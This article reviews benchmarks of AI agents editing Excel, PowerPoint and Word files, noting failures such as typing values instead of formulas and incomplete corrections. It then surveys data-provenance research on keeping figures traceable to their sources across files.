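Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MBABench-2.0* that *SpreadsheetBench 2* largely grades whether computed values match the reference. An agent that typed 475,000 into the total would pass that check, and so would one that left `=B4+B5` in place. Someone has to look at the formulas to find out whether agents tend to keep them or type over them.

The first version of *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) had agents build whole financial workbooks, using tasks from two modelling competitions and a training course. In one task, the agent receives a description of a fictional takeover and must produce linked financial statements and the return on the investment over ten years. Scoring covers accuracy, formulas and formatting. The formula criteria include whether the agent typed in numbers that it should have calculated.

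An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the marking. Its marks matched 92% of 408 judgements by human experts. It did even better on hardcoding: it detected all five hardcoded values that the researchers had planted in correct workbooks, and it matched the experts' verdict for all 12 agent-built workbooks in a published comparison.

Agents running Claude Fable 5 got the best overall scores, closely followed by those running GPT-5.6 Sol. The top score fell from 92.4 out of 100, by Anthropic's Claude Code, on tasks that need no deep financial expertise to 72.6, by OpenAI's Codex, on tasks that a recent graduate couldn't do without an experienced modeller's help. As in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the software around the model affected scores, and the same models scored much lower in the researchers' own setup.

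Experts who reviewed the workbooks found that Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and ChatGPT Pro tended to enter values instead of formulas, even though the first two are made for use inside Excel. The values were typically correct. Yen and colleagues suggest that the agents did the calculations elsewhere and failed to express them in the spreadsheet. The experts noticed this pattern but did not measure its rate, so users can't predict from it how many cells will be affected, and the products may have changed since.

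The clearest case came from the web version of Claude, whose workbooks the experts generally considered cleaner. For a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, the agent did the calculations outside Excel and pasted the results into the output columns. The numbers were right, but the AI judge failed the workbook because the missing logic made it "unauditable". In another task, the same agent added up the wrong four quarters for each period but still reached the expected answer because the quarterly figures were close together. That workbook still had its formulas, so the judge could find the mistake by reading them. If the agent had pasted that result too, the workbook would not have shown which quarters it had added.

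Editing a file by running a program protects the figures outside the edit, because they don't pass through the model. But the program can write a fixed result as easily as a formula, and it is often simpler for the agent to calculate everything in its own code and save only the answers.

*MBABench-2.0*, from October 2026, sets a stricter standard. It has 101 new tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours, and 129 criteria, including one against hardcoded numbers in formulas. Every agent receives house rules like those a firm gives its staff. To pass a task, an agent has to answer every question about the results correctly and meet almost all the other criteria. Poeltl and colleagues tested more than 20 agents, and the best passed 16% of the tasks. This pass rate isn't comparable with the 92.4 and 72.6 from the first version, which were average marks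 that gave credit for partly good work.

The agents had trouble with the figures themselves as well as their presentation, with numerical accuracy below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder. Many errors came from misreading the instructions, such as paying a full monthly salary twice a month. Agents also tied timelines to a particular period, which makes a model hard to change. One criterion is a single labelled start date from which the workbook calculates every other date. If an agent types the dates in separately, anyone who postpones a transaction by three months has to find and change each one.

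One task in the benchmark shows that a formula alone isn't enough either. The agent has to build a company forecast for each of 3,653 days and derive the monthly and yearly figures from the daily ones. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January. An agent that instead divides the yearly $36,500 by 12 gets $3,041.67. That formula works, but it traces back to the yearly total rather than to January's daily figures.

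### Why a correct value can still be untraceable

Suppose the agent in the example puts 11,400 in B2, calculates the figures that depend on it in its own program and pastes the results into the workbook. North revenue (£285,000), the total (£475,000), growth (18.75%) and North's share (60%) are now typed values, and all four are correct.

A backward check from the report's 60% now stops at B9, which contains only a number, with no references. The checker can divide 285,000 by 475,000 and get 60%, which shows that the figures agree but not that the agent calculated the share this way. The difference hardly matters for a percentage, because there are few ways to get it. But to find out whether the pasted results of the trading simulation were right, the checker would have to rebuild more than 1,000 rows of logic.

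The program that the agent ran did calculate the figures. If somebody keeps that program, its inputs and a note of the cells it filled, the figures still have a known origin outside the workbook. This can be sensible for a simulation too heavy for Excel, or for figures that a firm deliberately freezes on the publication date. But a colleague who receives only the workbook can't tell a deliberate freeze from a shortcut unless the agent or the user has labelled it.

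The pasted figures are hardcoded, so they won't update when the inputs change. If the price rises to £26, North revenue should become £296,400, total revenue £486,400, growth 21.6% and North's share 60.9%, but all four will stay as they were. In an earlier example, only the total was typed in, so it would stop matching the sum of the two regions after the next correction. Here the old figures still agree with one another, so a reader who checks that £285,000 and £190,000 add up to £475,000 will find nothing wrong. Only someone who multiplies 11,400 by £26, or changes an input to see what moves, will notice the problem.

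## Carrying one correction through a workbook, a deck and a report

Six of the ten figures that depend on the North unit count are outside the workbook, where no formula will update them. An agent that corrects B2 and keeps every formula intact has therefore done less than half the job. To finish it, the agent has to:

1. Find the authoritative evidence. If that is the sales ledger, the agent should check the user's 11,400 against it before changing anything.
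2. List everything that depends on the figure, which here means all ten figures across the three files.
3. Change whatever has become wrong. The slide's headline becomes "Revenue up 19% to £475k" and this year's bar drops to £475,000. In the report, revenue now "grew by almost a fifth to £0.5m", with 60% from North.
4. Leave the protected content alone, including the ledger and the wording around each figure.
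5. Keep formulas and chart data live. In the workbook, the agent should type only the new unit count and let the formulas do the rest. On the slide, it should update the data behind the chart instead of pasting in a picture of a new one.

The obvious under-edit is to correct the workbook but not the deck. Other under-edits leave a single file inconsistent. If the agent rewrites the slide's headline but not its chart, "£475k" will appear above a bar that still shows £500,000. If it updates the chart's cached values but not the embedded workbook, the bar will look right until somebody opens the chart's data, when it may revert to £500,000.

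An over-edit can be as small as tidying the report's paragraph and accidentally dropping a sentence. Changing the ledger to match the workbook would be worse, because it would destroy the evidence for the correction. Replacing "£0.5m" with "£475,000" is a borderline case, because the new figure is correct but the old one wasn't wrong and nobody asked for more precision. Telling the agent to change as little as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it makes under-editing more likely.

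On a long job, the agent may have to check the evidence again. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes an agent that read in a shop's settings that orders of 100 or more shipped free. The threshold then dropped to 50 without the agent seeing the change. The agent still answered that an order of 60 didn't qualify, because the old value was in its conversation history.

Even an explicit notice of a correction doesn't always help. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) 24 simulated tasks, such as matching invoices and revising a document against a fact sheet. In one version of each task, the final information was there from the start. In the other, one item was out of date, and the model received a notice of the correction when it first used that item. In most tasks, the model then had to reread the source to get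 the new content. The models succeeded in 129 of 360 attempts at the first version and 97 of 360 at the second. In 52 cases, a model succeeded at the first version of a task but failed the second, and in 20 cases the reverse happened. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these differences are luck, but luck alone should have produced about as many gains as losses.

### A benchmark that checks both obligations

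Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested AI products on this kind of job. Their benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks that involve editing existing Excel, PowerPoint and Word files. They froze the results in September 2026. These cover three products (WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex) and 510 outcomes, one for each task and product.

Each task has two sets of checks. One set tests the required updates, such as whether the bar on a slide now stands at the corrected value. The other compares protected content with the files the agent started from. If each check *c* counts as 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, the verdict on a task with *k* checks is

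*A* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ

A single failure makes the product zero, so an edit passes only if every required update and every preservation check passes. To test this rule, Wu and Wu took correct solutions to the 50 easy tasks and added one unrelated change to each. All 50 altered solutions failed, although they averaged 90 out of 100 on a separate partial score.

| Tier | Tasks | Files to edit | WorkBuddy passed | Doubao passed | Codex passed |
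|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | One | 43 (86%) | 29 (58%) | 42 (84%) |
| Medium | 70 | One main file, sometimes with a linked one | 37 (53%) | 35 (50%) | 44 (63%) |
| Hard | 50 | A workbook, a deck and a document | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the easy tier, Codex made all 50 requested changes correctly, but it failed eight tasks because a hidden worksheet called "Lists" had become visible in the edited workbook. Wu and Wu don't claim that this made the workbooks unusable, and a sheet with that name may hold only the options for a drop-down menu. But people also hide sheets they don't want a client to see, and someone who checked only the corrected cells would not notice that a hidden sheet was now visible.

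Doubao's 58% is harder to interpret. It passed 28 of the 30 easy tasks with workbooks and documents but only one of the 20 with slide decks. The other 19 decks each scored 10 out of 100, the score for a deck that is readable but fails everything else. If a deck's structure no longer matches the original, the checker can't identify the objects and marks the content as wrong without examining it. Doubao may therefore have made many of those edits correctly.

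For WorkBuddy and Codex, the published counts for the medium tier make it possible to separate the two kinds of failure:

| Result on the 70 medium tasks | WorkBuddy | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 37 | 44 |
| Failed only on required updates | 11 | 17 |
| Failed only on protected content | 8 | 5 |
| Failed on both | 14 | 4 |

Codex's failures were mostly under-edits. Of its 26 failed tasks, 21 had required updates that were wrong or missing, and in nine it changed protected content. WorkBuddy's failures were more evenly mixed. Of its 33 failed tasks, 25 had wrong or missing updates, and in 22 it changed protected content. Some checks cover the file's structure rather than its content, so these counts overstate how often a reader would see a wrong figure.

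Twenty of the medium tasks involve updating material across formats, which makes them the closest match to the example. WorkBuddy passed 13 of them, Doubao 8 and Codex 11, for a total of 32 out of 60 attempts (53%).

### One success and three failures

One of those 20 tasks concerns California's electricity total for January 2024. The workbook gave it as 20,705,477 MWh, with two digits swapped, while the authoritative records implied 20,075,477. The agent had to correct the workbook, the conclusions, and a slide's chart and its embedded data, while leaving the raw records and the figures for other states and months unchanged. All three products passed. Current agents can therefore carry a correction from a workbook into a deck without altering the surrounding content, at least when the request names one figure and the evidence is clear.

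In another task, WorkBuddy produced the right values and chart data, but the workbook failed two checks on whether its formulas were still editable and still responded to the source data. The person who ran WorkBuddy reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. The logs confirm that the workbook no longer updated when the source data changed, but they don't show why. Codex passed the same task, so the damage was avoidable.

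Poeltl and colleagues found that Excel add-ins and two leading coding agents consistently built their output summaries from formulas when they created a workbook, but other agents running in Codex often left the summary as typed text.

The third case involves a new rule that counted a flight as delayed if it was at least 15 minutes late. WorkBuddy changed the definition, but a paragraph and a table still described a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late as on time. Like "a quarter" in the example report, "on time" contains no digits to search for. The agent had to apply the new rule to each flight and check which ones changed status.

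The last case is an over-edit in a sentence that did need editing. A payment was now due 30 days after acceptance. WorkBuddy wrote the new deadline into the text and a table, but in both places it dropped the condition that the supplier must provide a compliant invoice. A reviewer looking for "30 days" would find it in both places, but would have to compare the new sentence with the old one to notice the missing condition.

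All three products passed the electricity task and failed the flight and payment tasks, though Wu and Wu describe only WorkBuddy's mistakes in those two. These results are only a hint that agents handle a changed number better than a changed rule or condition, because Wu and Wu picked the cases as illustrations and did not count how often each kind of mistake occurs.

### No passes on the hard tier

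The hard tasks are much larger. Each starts with a workbook of 160,000 to 220,000 rows, a deck of more than 100 slides, a document of roughly 90 to 100 pages, and two or three evidence files. In some tasks, a manager has approved only part of a change, or an amendment arrives late. In eight of the hard tasks, the agent has to ask a question before it starts.

| Result on the 50 hard tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
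|---|---|---|---|
| Complete file sets delivered | 46 | 50 | 49 |
| File sets that passed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score for required updates | 41.3 | 35.1 | 43.8 |
| Average score for protected content | 82.8 | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| Sets with a mismatch in protected document text | 34 | 45 | 49 |
| Sets with a mismatch in protected cells or formulas | 33 | 44 | 35 |

The two averages for WorkBuddy leave out the four tasks for which it delivered nothing.

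A user who received one of these file sets would have had little reason to suspect a problem, since all three files were there and the checker could open them. The zeros are good evidence that a user can infer almost nothing from delivery about whether the job is complete, but they are much weaker evidence of how bad the files were.

Part of the reason is that the chance of failure compounds across checks. The checker recorded 34 to 63 results for each complete set. An agent that independently passed each of 50 checks 95% of the time would still fail at least one in about 92% of tasks.

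However, the products averaged only between 35 and 44 out of 100 on required updates, and none of the 145 delivered sets had every required update correct. Overly strict preservation checks therefore can't be the only reason for the zeros. On most hard tasks, required updates count for 80% of the overall score and protected content for 20%, so an agent that returned the files untouched would get 20. The three products averaged 46, 44 and 51.

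Those averages also show that the agents did useful work. WorkBuddy's best result scored 90 and put the approved figure of 43,600 for France in both the workbook and the chart. The set failed because of a review note and some changes to protected content. Nobody has measured how long a person would take to fix it, which could be a few minutes or an afternoon.

No person has judged any of the outputs independently, and Wu and Wu found that their checker sometimes rejects good work. In a medium task, Codex put the California total into a chart as 20.075477 million MWh, which matches the approved figure exactly. The checker failed it because the reference value was rounded to 20.0755 million MWh. The difference is 23 MWh, or about one part in a million, but the checker allowed far less than 1 MWh. In another task, slide notes stated that four cancelled flights were excluded from a rate, but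 the checker marked them wrong because they lacked one particular Chinese phrase. The checker may also have been wrong to reject five of WorkBuddy's seven failures on easy tasks. All five were Word files, and the operator attributed the failures to renumbered style identifiers, which a reader would never see, though this is unconfirmed in the logs.

The products also didn't get equal chances. WorkBuddy needed three attempts to deliver one easy task, and Doubao's hard results come from a final version after reruns and corrections. The records don't show how many attempts produced Codex's easy and hard results. Wu and Wu also can't rule out that some runs had access to the answers. These are good reasons not to rank the products, but they cast less doubt on the zero scores, because retries and leaked answers should raise scores, whereas an over-strict checker lowers them.

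The 50 hard tasks also draw on only four sets of source material, with invented approvals and staff, so an AI that handles one large workbook poorly could fail a dozen of them.

### A benchmark with a human check

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the human checking that OfficeEditBench lacks. Its 210 tasks cover Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, and 60 of them require the agent to combine several documents. A doctoral student reviewed 128 of the automatic checker's verdicts and agreed with 122. Of the other six, the checker had wrongly passed three files and wrongly failed three. In one of the wrongly passed files, the agent had put the slides in the right order but changed their dimensions, which the checker didn't test.

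The best setup, GPT-5.5 in Codex with written guidance for each file type, passed 67% of all tasks. Across the setups in which Jiang and colleagues ran it, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 72.5% of tasks that required a single edit but only 23.7% of those involving several documents. The average slightly understates the model's ability because one setup restricted it to a fixed set of document tools, and it passed only 13.8% of all tasks there.

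A pass rate of about a quarter is poor, but it is higher than the zeros in OfficeEditBench, where Codex ran a newer OpenAI model. The tasks probably explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues built compact files and checked selected features of each one, whereas the hard tier of OfficeEditBench combines very large files with dozens of checks. The zeros therefore don't necessarily apply to every job that spans three files. A correction to a short deck and a ten-page report should go better.

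DocOps also suggests that the workbook is the most fragile of the files. Averaged over all models and setups, Excel had the highest pass rate of the four formats for single edits. For longer jobs within one file it had the lowest:

| Format | Pass rate on longer jobs within one file |
|---|---|
| PDF | 23.3% |
| Word | 20.3% |
| PowerPoint | 12.9% |
| Excel | 5.8% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between parts of a workbook. An edit to a worksheet can break a formula somewhere else, whereas rearranging the pages of a PDF rarely affects what is on them. The most common failure was a file that looked plausible but broke a specific requirement, for example by containing a typed value where the task called for a formula. WorkBuddy's lost AVERAGE formula is the same kind of failure.

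### Finding the passages that must change together

Many of these failures start in the second step, listing what depends on the figure. In a report, the agent has to work out from the text which passages depend on which.

Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, do this by building a map of the document before any editing starts. LEDGER, a system from Microsoft, splits a document into units such as sections, paragraphs, tables and figures, and makes each one a node in a graph. It then draws four kinds of link:

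- A reference link joins a passage to something it names, such as "Figure 3".
- A dependence link joins a passage to an earlier one that it needs in order to make sense. A language model tests this by imagining the earlier passage gone and asking whether the later one becomes incomplete or ambiguous.
- A containment link joins a section to the paragraphs inside it.
- A relatedness link joins passages on similar topics. The system turns a summary of each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, and links two passages if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is above 0.7.

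When a user asks for an edit, LEDGER finds the relevant passage and follows its links to what it relies on and what relies on it. It ranks the results, with references first and relatedness last, and gives the editing model as many as fit into about 1,500 tokens. After the edit, it checks for broken references, terms changed in one place but not another, and passages that no longer agree in meaning.

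In a worked example, an author strengthens a theorem in a paper on hotel pricing. Three later passages cite the theorem by number, and two also call it "the optimality guarantee" or "our main theorem". LEDGER retrieves about 1,200 of the paper's 10,000 tokens and replaces seven paragraphs to match the new result.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,900 cases with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For comparison, the same models received the whole document instead of a selection. Consistency, which covers whether references still work and terms still match, rose from 56.6% to 76.5% on average. Experiments with fewer kinds of link show where the gain came from:

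| Links in the graph | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Containment only | 63.5% |
| Containment and relatedness | 66.1% |
| Containment, relatedness and dependence | 70.8% |
| All four | 76.5% |

A model did worse when shown the whole document than when shown only the relevant 15% of it. This agrees with the earlier finding that irrelevant files make long editing jobs less reliable.

The reported pass rate rose even more, from 41.0% to 78.1%, but that figure conflicts with Wang and colleagues' definition. A case passes only if it is consistent and also meets the other criteria, so the pass rate can't be higher than the consistency rate. The consistency figures are safer to use. They come from automatic checks that agreed with the majority of human judgements in 94% of a sample of 200 cases.

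The documents were synthetic, with planted cross-references in stock phrases such as "as shown in Figure X", which are easier to find than the connections in most business reports. Of the 1,900 cases, 780 repeated the same kinds of edit on documents of different lengths. LEDGER scored 86% for consistency when an edit affected cross-references, but only 54% when it had to move, merge or renumber sections.

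The example report would be a harder case. Reference links brought the largest gain, but they would miss the sentence saying that revenue "grew by a quarter to £0.5m", because it doesn't name a table or figure. The dependence test might miss it too, because the sentence makes sense without the passage that explains the growth figure. The test also covers only earlier passages, usually nearby ones, so it would not link an opening summary to the detailed results 30 pages later. That leaves relatedness, which has the lowest priority and can show that two passages are both about revenue, but not that one takes its number from the other.

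LEDGER's graph also covers only one document at a time. It might connect "a quarter" to a growth table elsewhere in the report, but not to cell B8 in the workbook, where the correction takes effect.

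## Keeping a figure connected to its source

LEDGER has to work out connections after somebody has finished writing. It is easier to record them when a figure moves from one file to another, because whoever moves it usually knows then where it came from. According to the article *Data Provenance* (Buneman and Tan, 2018), database researchers took up this problem in the 1990s, after biologists assembling databases of molecular sequences complained that they were losing track of their sources. An earlier talk of the same name (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) warned that people typically lose this information when they copy, transcribe or transform data.

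### Where, why and how

Researchers distinguish three kinds of provenance, which give different answers for the corrected "£475k" on the slide:

| Kind | What it records | For "£475k" |
|---|---|---|
| Where-provenance | The place someone copied the value from | Cell B6 |
| Why-provenance | The inputs that justify the value | B2, B3 and B5 |
| How-provenance | The way those inputs combine | B2 × B3 + B5 |

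The formal definitions concern rows in database tables, so this use of them for a workbook is a little loose.

*Where-provenance* matters most when the same value appears in several places. Suppose again that the firm keeps separate prices for North and South, both £25. A slide that gives North's price as "£25" looks right whichever cell it came from, but if somebody copied South's price, the slide will be wrong once the two prices differ. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) describes a travel database in which an agency's name appears in two tables. Two queries always return the same names but copy them from different tables, so where-provenance depends on how the query is written as well as on the answer.

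The trail of copies ends at B6. Nobody copied 475,000 into that cell, because a formula calculated it.

*Why-provenance* consists of one or more sets of inputs, each of which is enough to produce the result. Cheney and colleagues call such a set a witness. The £475,000 has one witness, containing the North count, the price and South's revenue, because the total needs all three. Other results have several witnesses. If the report lists every region where the firm made a sale, and the ledger contains two invoices for North, either invoice is enough to put North on the list. A reviewer who finds that one invoice is false then knows that North can stay. A plain list of both invoices would not show that either one is enough.

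Why-provenance still does not record the calculation. A faulty formula, B2 × (B3 + B5), uses the same three inputs as the correct one but would put revenue above £2 billion.

*How-provenance* fills this gap with an expression. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as a polynomial whose variables stand for the input records. Multiplication means that a query used records together, and addition separates alternative ways of getting the same result. In one of their examples, two rows of a result both depend on records *r* and *s*, but the polynomials differ:

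- First row: 2*r*² + *rs*
- Second row: 2*s*² + *rs*

The query can produce the first row in three ways, two of which use *r* twice and one of which uses *r* with *s*. A reviewer can set *r* to 0 to see what happens if *r* is false. The first polynomial becomes 0 and the second becomes 2*s*², so only the second row remains. A list containing only "*r* and *s*" wouldn't show this difference, because it is the same for both rows.

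The same polynomial can also be used to count copies of the first row in the result. If the database holds five copies of *r* and one of *s*, substituting those numbers gives 2 × 25 + 5 = 55 copies. Substitution works with values from any *commutative semiring*, a system with addition and multiplication that follow the rules of school algebra but don't need subtraction.

### Why totals and ratios are harder

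In these polynomials, a variable stands for a record, not the amount in it. That is enough for a list of regions, where withdrawing a record can only remove entries. But withdrawing a record can also change the value of a total. If the firm withdraws South's figure, the total stays in the workbook but falls from £475,000 to £285,000.

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, proved that polynomials attached to whole rows cannot track aggregates, such as sums, while meeting two requirements. The first is that ordinary data must give ordinary answers. The second is that deleting a record before the calculation must give the same answer as calculating first and then setting the record's variable to 0.

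The proof takes the maximum of two records, 10 and 20. The answer is 10 only if the record for 20 is missing, so a row containing the answer 10 needs an annotation that becomes false when that record is present. A polynomial without subtraction can't do this, because adding a record never turns it from true to false. Sums have a similar problem.

Adding a way to express "this record is absent" would meet both requirements, but the result would then need a separate row for each possible total. The two regions have four possible totals (£0, £190,000, £285,000 and £475,000). A ledger with 500 entries has 2^500 combinations of present and absent entries, a number with 151 digits, and in the worst case each combination has a different total.

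Amsterdamer and colleagues therefore attach the variables to the amounts as well as to the rows. If *n* marks North's figure and *s* marks South's, this year's revenue in thousands of pounds is

*n* ⊗ 285 + *s* ⊗ 190

The symbol ⊗ links an amount to its record. Setting both variables to 1 gives 475, and setting *s* to 0 gives 285. With this notation, a ledger of 500 entries needs only 500 terms.

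This method covers operations in which order and grouping don't matter, such as sums, products, minimums and maximums. Division is not one of them, since 285 ÷ 475 is 60% but 475 ÷ 285 is 167%. Amsterdamer and colleagues get averages by keeping a sum and a count. North's share can be treated in the same way, by keeping the two totals apart and dividing last:

(*n* ⊗ 285) ÷ (*n* ⊗ 285 + *s* ⊗ 190)

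This gives 60% with both records and 100% if South's is withdrawn. A source record for a percentage must therefore cover the denominator as well as the numerator. For growth, the record must also include last year's revenue, which is easy to forget because nobody is editing it.

Comparisons are also difficult because whether North "supplied more than half" of revenue depends on which records count. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the comparison as a symbol until somebody decides which records to include. Researchers are still working on queries that filter by a total, such as a list of regions with revenue above £200,000. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) proposes a method that avoids these symbols by using monus, a form of subtraction that on ordinary counts stops at zero.

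ProvSQL, an add-on for the PostgreSQL database, implements some of this theory. It can report a source location for each cell in a query's result, but this feature is off by default because it slows down every query. It can also trace a figure only through a query, and most figures are added to slides without one.

### Recording copy and paste

*Provenance Management in Curated Databases* (Buneman, Chapman and Cheney, 2006) studies data that people move by hand. Experts assemble a *curated database* largely by copying entries from other databases and correcting them. In the paper's example, a biologist copies protein records from several public databases and adjusts them to fit her own. A year later, two of her entries conflict. She can't remember where they came from, and the public databases have changed, so repeating her searches no longer gives the same results. She may have to discard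 the data or spend hours tracking down the right values.

Buneman and colleagues built an editor that intercepts three operations (insert, delete and copy) and writes them to a separate table. In their format, part of the correction to the three office files would look like this:

| Transaction | Operation | Location | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete | Workbook, North units | None |
| 2 | Insert | Workbook, North units | None |
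| 3 | Copy | Slide headline, amount | Workbook, total revenue |
| 4 | Insert | Report, growth phrase | None |

A program can use such a table to find the transaction that first created an item and every transaction that copied it or changed anything inside it. The table does not store the values. The record for "almost a fifth" is also the weakest of the four, because the agent composed the phrase instead of copying it. For calculated values, Buneman and colleagues consider recording no source, all the inputs, or an expression that shows the calculation. They regard the expression as the most general choice.

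They compared four ways of storing the table:

- The *naive* method writes a record for every item an operation affects. Copying a block of eight cells takes nine records, one for the block and one for each cell.
- The *transactional* method records only the net result when the user commits a group of changes. If an agent pastes £500k, notices the mistake and pastes £475k before committing, no trace of the £500k remains.
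- The *hierarchical* method writes one record for the block and infers the sources of the cells inside it. This loses no information.
- The *combined* method groups changes and also uses one record per block.

The tests used sequences of 3,500 and 14,000 operations. Buneman and colleagues estimate that the longer sequence could represent six months of work by four curators. Most of the sequences were random, because realistic records of manual editing were hard to collect. Each copy involved four items. In the main tests, the transactional methods committed after every five operations.

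The naive method increased the time per operation by up to about 28%. The combined method added at most 6% and cut storage to about a fifth. The hierarchical method was fast for copies but slower than the naive one for inserts, because it had to check first whether a record was needed. Transactional records were the fastest to search, by a factor of about 2.5, only because there were fewer of them. Committing took longer as groups grew, but no more than a second or two for groups of up to 100 operations.

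These measurements come from a 2006 computer with 640 MB of memory, so the percentages won't carry over exactly. But a deck with a few dozen pasted figures is tiny by comparison, so overhead is a poor reason not to record their sources.

This is the closest precedent for figures in office files because, in both settings, people move individual values between systems that nobody controls as a whole, correct them after pasting, and can't rely on the owner of a source to announce a change. Most other database research on provenance starts from a query that produces the whole result, and a slide has no such query.

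The method would still need some adaptation. It relies on addresses that each identify one item, and cell references don't do this reliably. If somebody inserts a row near the top of the workbook, total revenue moves from B6 to B7, and a stored reference to B6 leads to South's revenue. A name attached to the cell would move with it. The method also works only if every change goes through the recording editor. If somebody reads the total on one screen and types it into a slide, the table shows only an insertion.

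Even a complete table doesn't preserve the source. It might show that the slide's amount came from the workbook's total in March, but by June that cell may contain something else. Buneman and colleagues therefore recommend archiving the source as well as recording the copy. Buneman and Tan report that for biological databases, where most changes are additions, keeping a year's history typically adds only a small percentage to the storage needed.

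Buneman and Tan also propose building such records into ordinary copy and paste. The copy command would generate a token for the source document or spreadsheet, and the paste command would store that token with the destination file. An AI agent that moves a figure by running a program could keep such a record with little extra work, since the program must already specify which cell to read and where to write the result.

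### One AI edit in a standard format

If the workbook and the deck keep their records in different formats, somebody has to translate between them. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the organisation that develops technical standards for the web, provides a shared vocabulary. It has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a particular version of a headline.
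- An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on entities, for example by editing a file.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened. The term covers people, organisations and running software, so it is broader than "AI agent".

Suppose an analyst asks the AI agent to update the slide's headline after the correction. The edit would look like this in PROV:

| From | Relation | To |
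|---|---|---|
| Headline edit | Used | Old headline, total of £475,000, growth of 18.75% |
| New headline | WasGeneratedBy | Headline edit |
| New headline | WasDerivedFrom | Total of £475,000, growth of 18.75% |
| New headline | WasDerivedFrom, as a revision | Old headline |
| Headline edit | WasAssociatedWith | AI agent, with the analyst's request as its plan |
| AI agent | ActedOnBehalfOf | Analyst |

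The old and new headlines are separate entities because their text differs. Likewise, the £500,000 total before the correction and the £475,000 total after it are separate entities, even though both were in B6. The record therefore stays true when somebody edits the workbook again. The last line of the table matters for accountability because, in PROV, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

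A result isn't necessarily derived from everything used while making it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. An AI agent might likewise open the report while editing the headline but take nothing from the report. Software can detect which files the agent opened and fill in the "Used" line automatically. "WasDerivedFrom" is harder to automate, because PROV doesn't define when one thing counts as derived from another. If the agent fills in that line, it is only the agent's claim, and a reviewer still has to compare the headline with the cells.

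Records in the same format may also fail to connect. Buneman and Tan point out that it isn't clear how to join the PROV graphs of two activities that interact. In the example, the workbook's record and the deck's record would at least have to identify the same version of the total in the same way. If one record identifies a cell and the other identifies a saved file, a program can't tell that both refer to the same £475,000.

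### Live links, pasted values and generated documents

Someone preparing the deck has to decide how the figure should get there in the first place. The main choices are a live link, a pasted value with a note of its source, and a document that a program generates from the data. They behave differently if the price later rises from £25 to £26, which takes total revenue to £486,400:

| Method | Amount on the slide after the price rise | Typical failure |
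|---|---|---|
| Live link | £486k after a refresh | The link breaks, or the figure changes after sign-off |
| Pasted value with a source note | £475k | The copy goes stale |
| Generated document | £486k after the next run | The program has the wrong rule or wording |

A live link suits a draft because people are still changing the workbook and want the deck to update with it. Links can break, as they did at the food wholesaler, but a reader might then notice an error message or an old date.

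A working link can do more harm after sign-off. Suppose a director approves the deck on Monday with revenue of £475k. On Tuesday, a colleague tries out the £26 price and saves the workbook. When somebody refreshes the deck, the slide shows £486k, which the director never saw. A backward check won't reveal the problem, because the source cell now contains £486,400. If the growth rate in the headline was typed, it will still be based on the old total.

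Buneman and Tan describe the same weakness in links to online databases. Such a link usually leads to the latest version, so it stops being a valid reference to the data originally cited. It also often leads to the whole database, so the reader has to find the relevant entry. Linking to a saved version solves the first problem, but then the figure no longer updates and the link is only a source note.

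For a pasted value, a useful note might read: "Total revenue, £475,000, cell B6 of the annual workbook, version saved on 4 March." Including the exact value lets a reader compare it with the current cell. If the cell now contains £486,400, the reader knows that the workbook has changed since the paste. Without the note, the reader can't tell whether the pasted figure is out of date or was mistyped.

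How much else to record depends on what readers will want to ask. In Buneman and Tan's example of a sales figure in a company's earnings report, the source data and the program or query behind the report are often enough. If the company combined regional results to get the figure, the record may also need to include the programs that calculated them.

The pasted value goes stale because nothing prompts anyone to compare it with its source. Notes also depend on people's diligence, and Buneman and colleagues describe manual record-keeping as time-consuming, error-prone and often incomplete. If somebody copies "£475k" from the deck into a press release, they probably won't copy the note with it.

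In a generated document, the figure is the output of a program that reads the data, much as a cell is the output of a formula. The program serves as how-provenance. It can use the same calculation for the slide and the report, so their figures stay consistent as long as somebody regenerates both. But somebody has to write and maintain the program, and rerunning it after sign-off changes an approved document, as a live link does.

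The wording can also stop making sense. If a template says "Revenue up X% to Y" and revenue falls from £400,000 to £388,000, the headline becomes "Revenue up -3% to £388k". Both figures are correct and traceable, but a careful writer would have written "Revenue down 3% to £388k".

A reasonable compromise is to use links or generated text while the figures are changing, then replace them with fixed values and source notes at sign-off and save the workbook with the document. This advice is based on how each method fails, not on a trial comparing them. Phrases like "a quarter" remain a problem, because most templates leave them for somebody to type.

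### Phrases that a program calculates from data

*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) links even the ordinary wording in generated documents to its source data. It uses Fluid, an open-source programming language that tracks which data each result depends on. In a web article written with Fluid, a reader can point at a phrase such as "does not further improve" and see the relevant numbers highlighted in a table. The phrase depends on those numbers, so different numbers could have produced "further improves" instead.

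Writing the code by hand would take too long for most authors, so a language model does it:

1. The author supplies a finished text and its data. An AI component marks phrases that a program might be able to calculate, including numbers, comparisons and trend words.
2. The author picks a phrase, and a second component writes a Fluid expression for it.
3. The system runs the expression and compares the result with the phrase. If the expression fails or gives something else, the system tells the model what went wrong and lets it try again, up to a limit.
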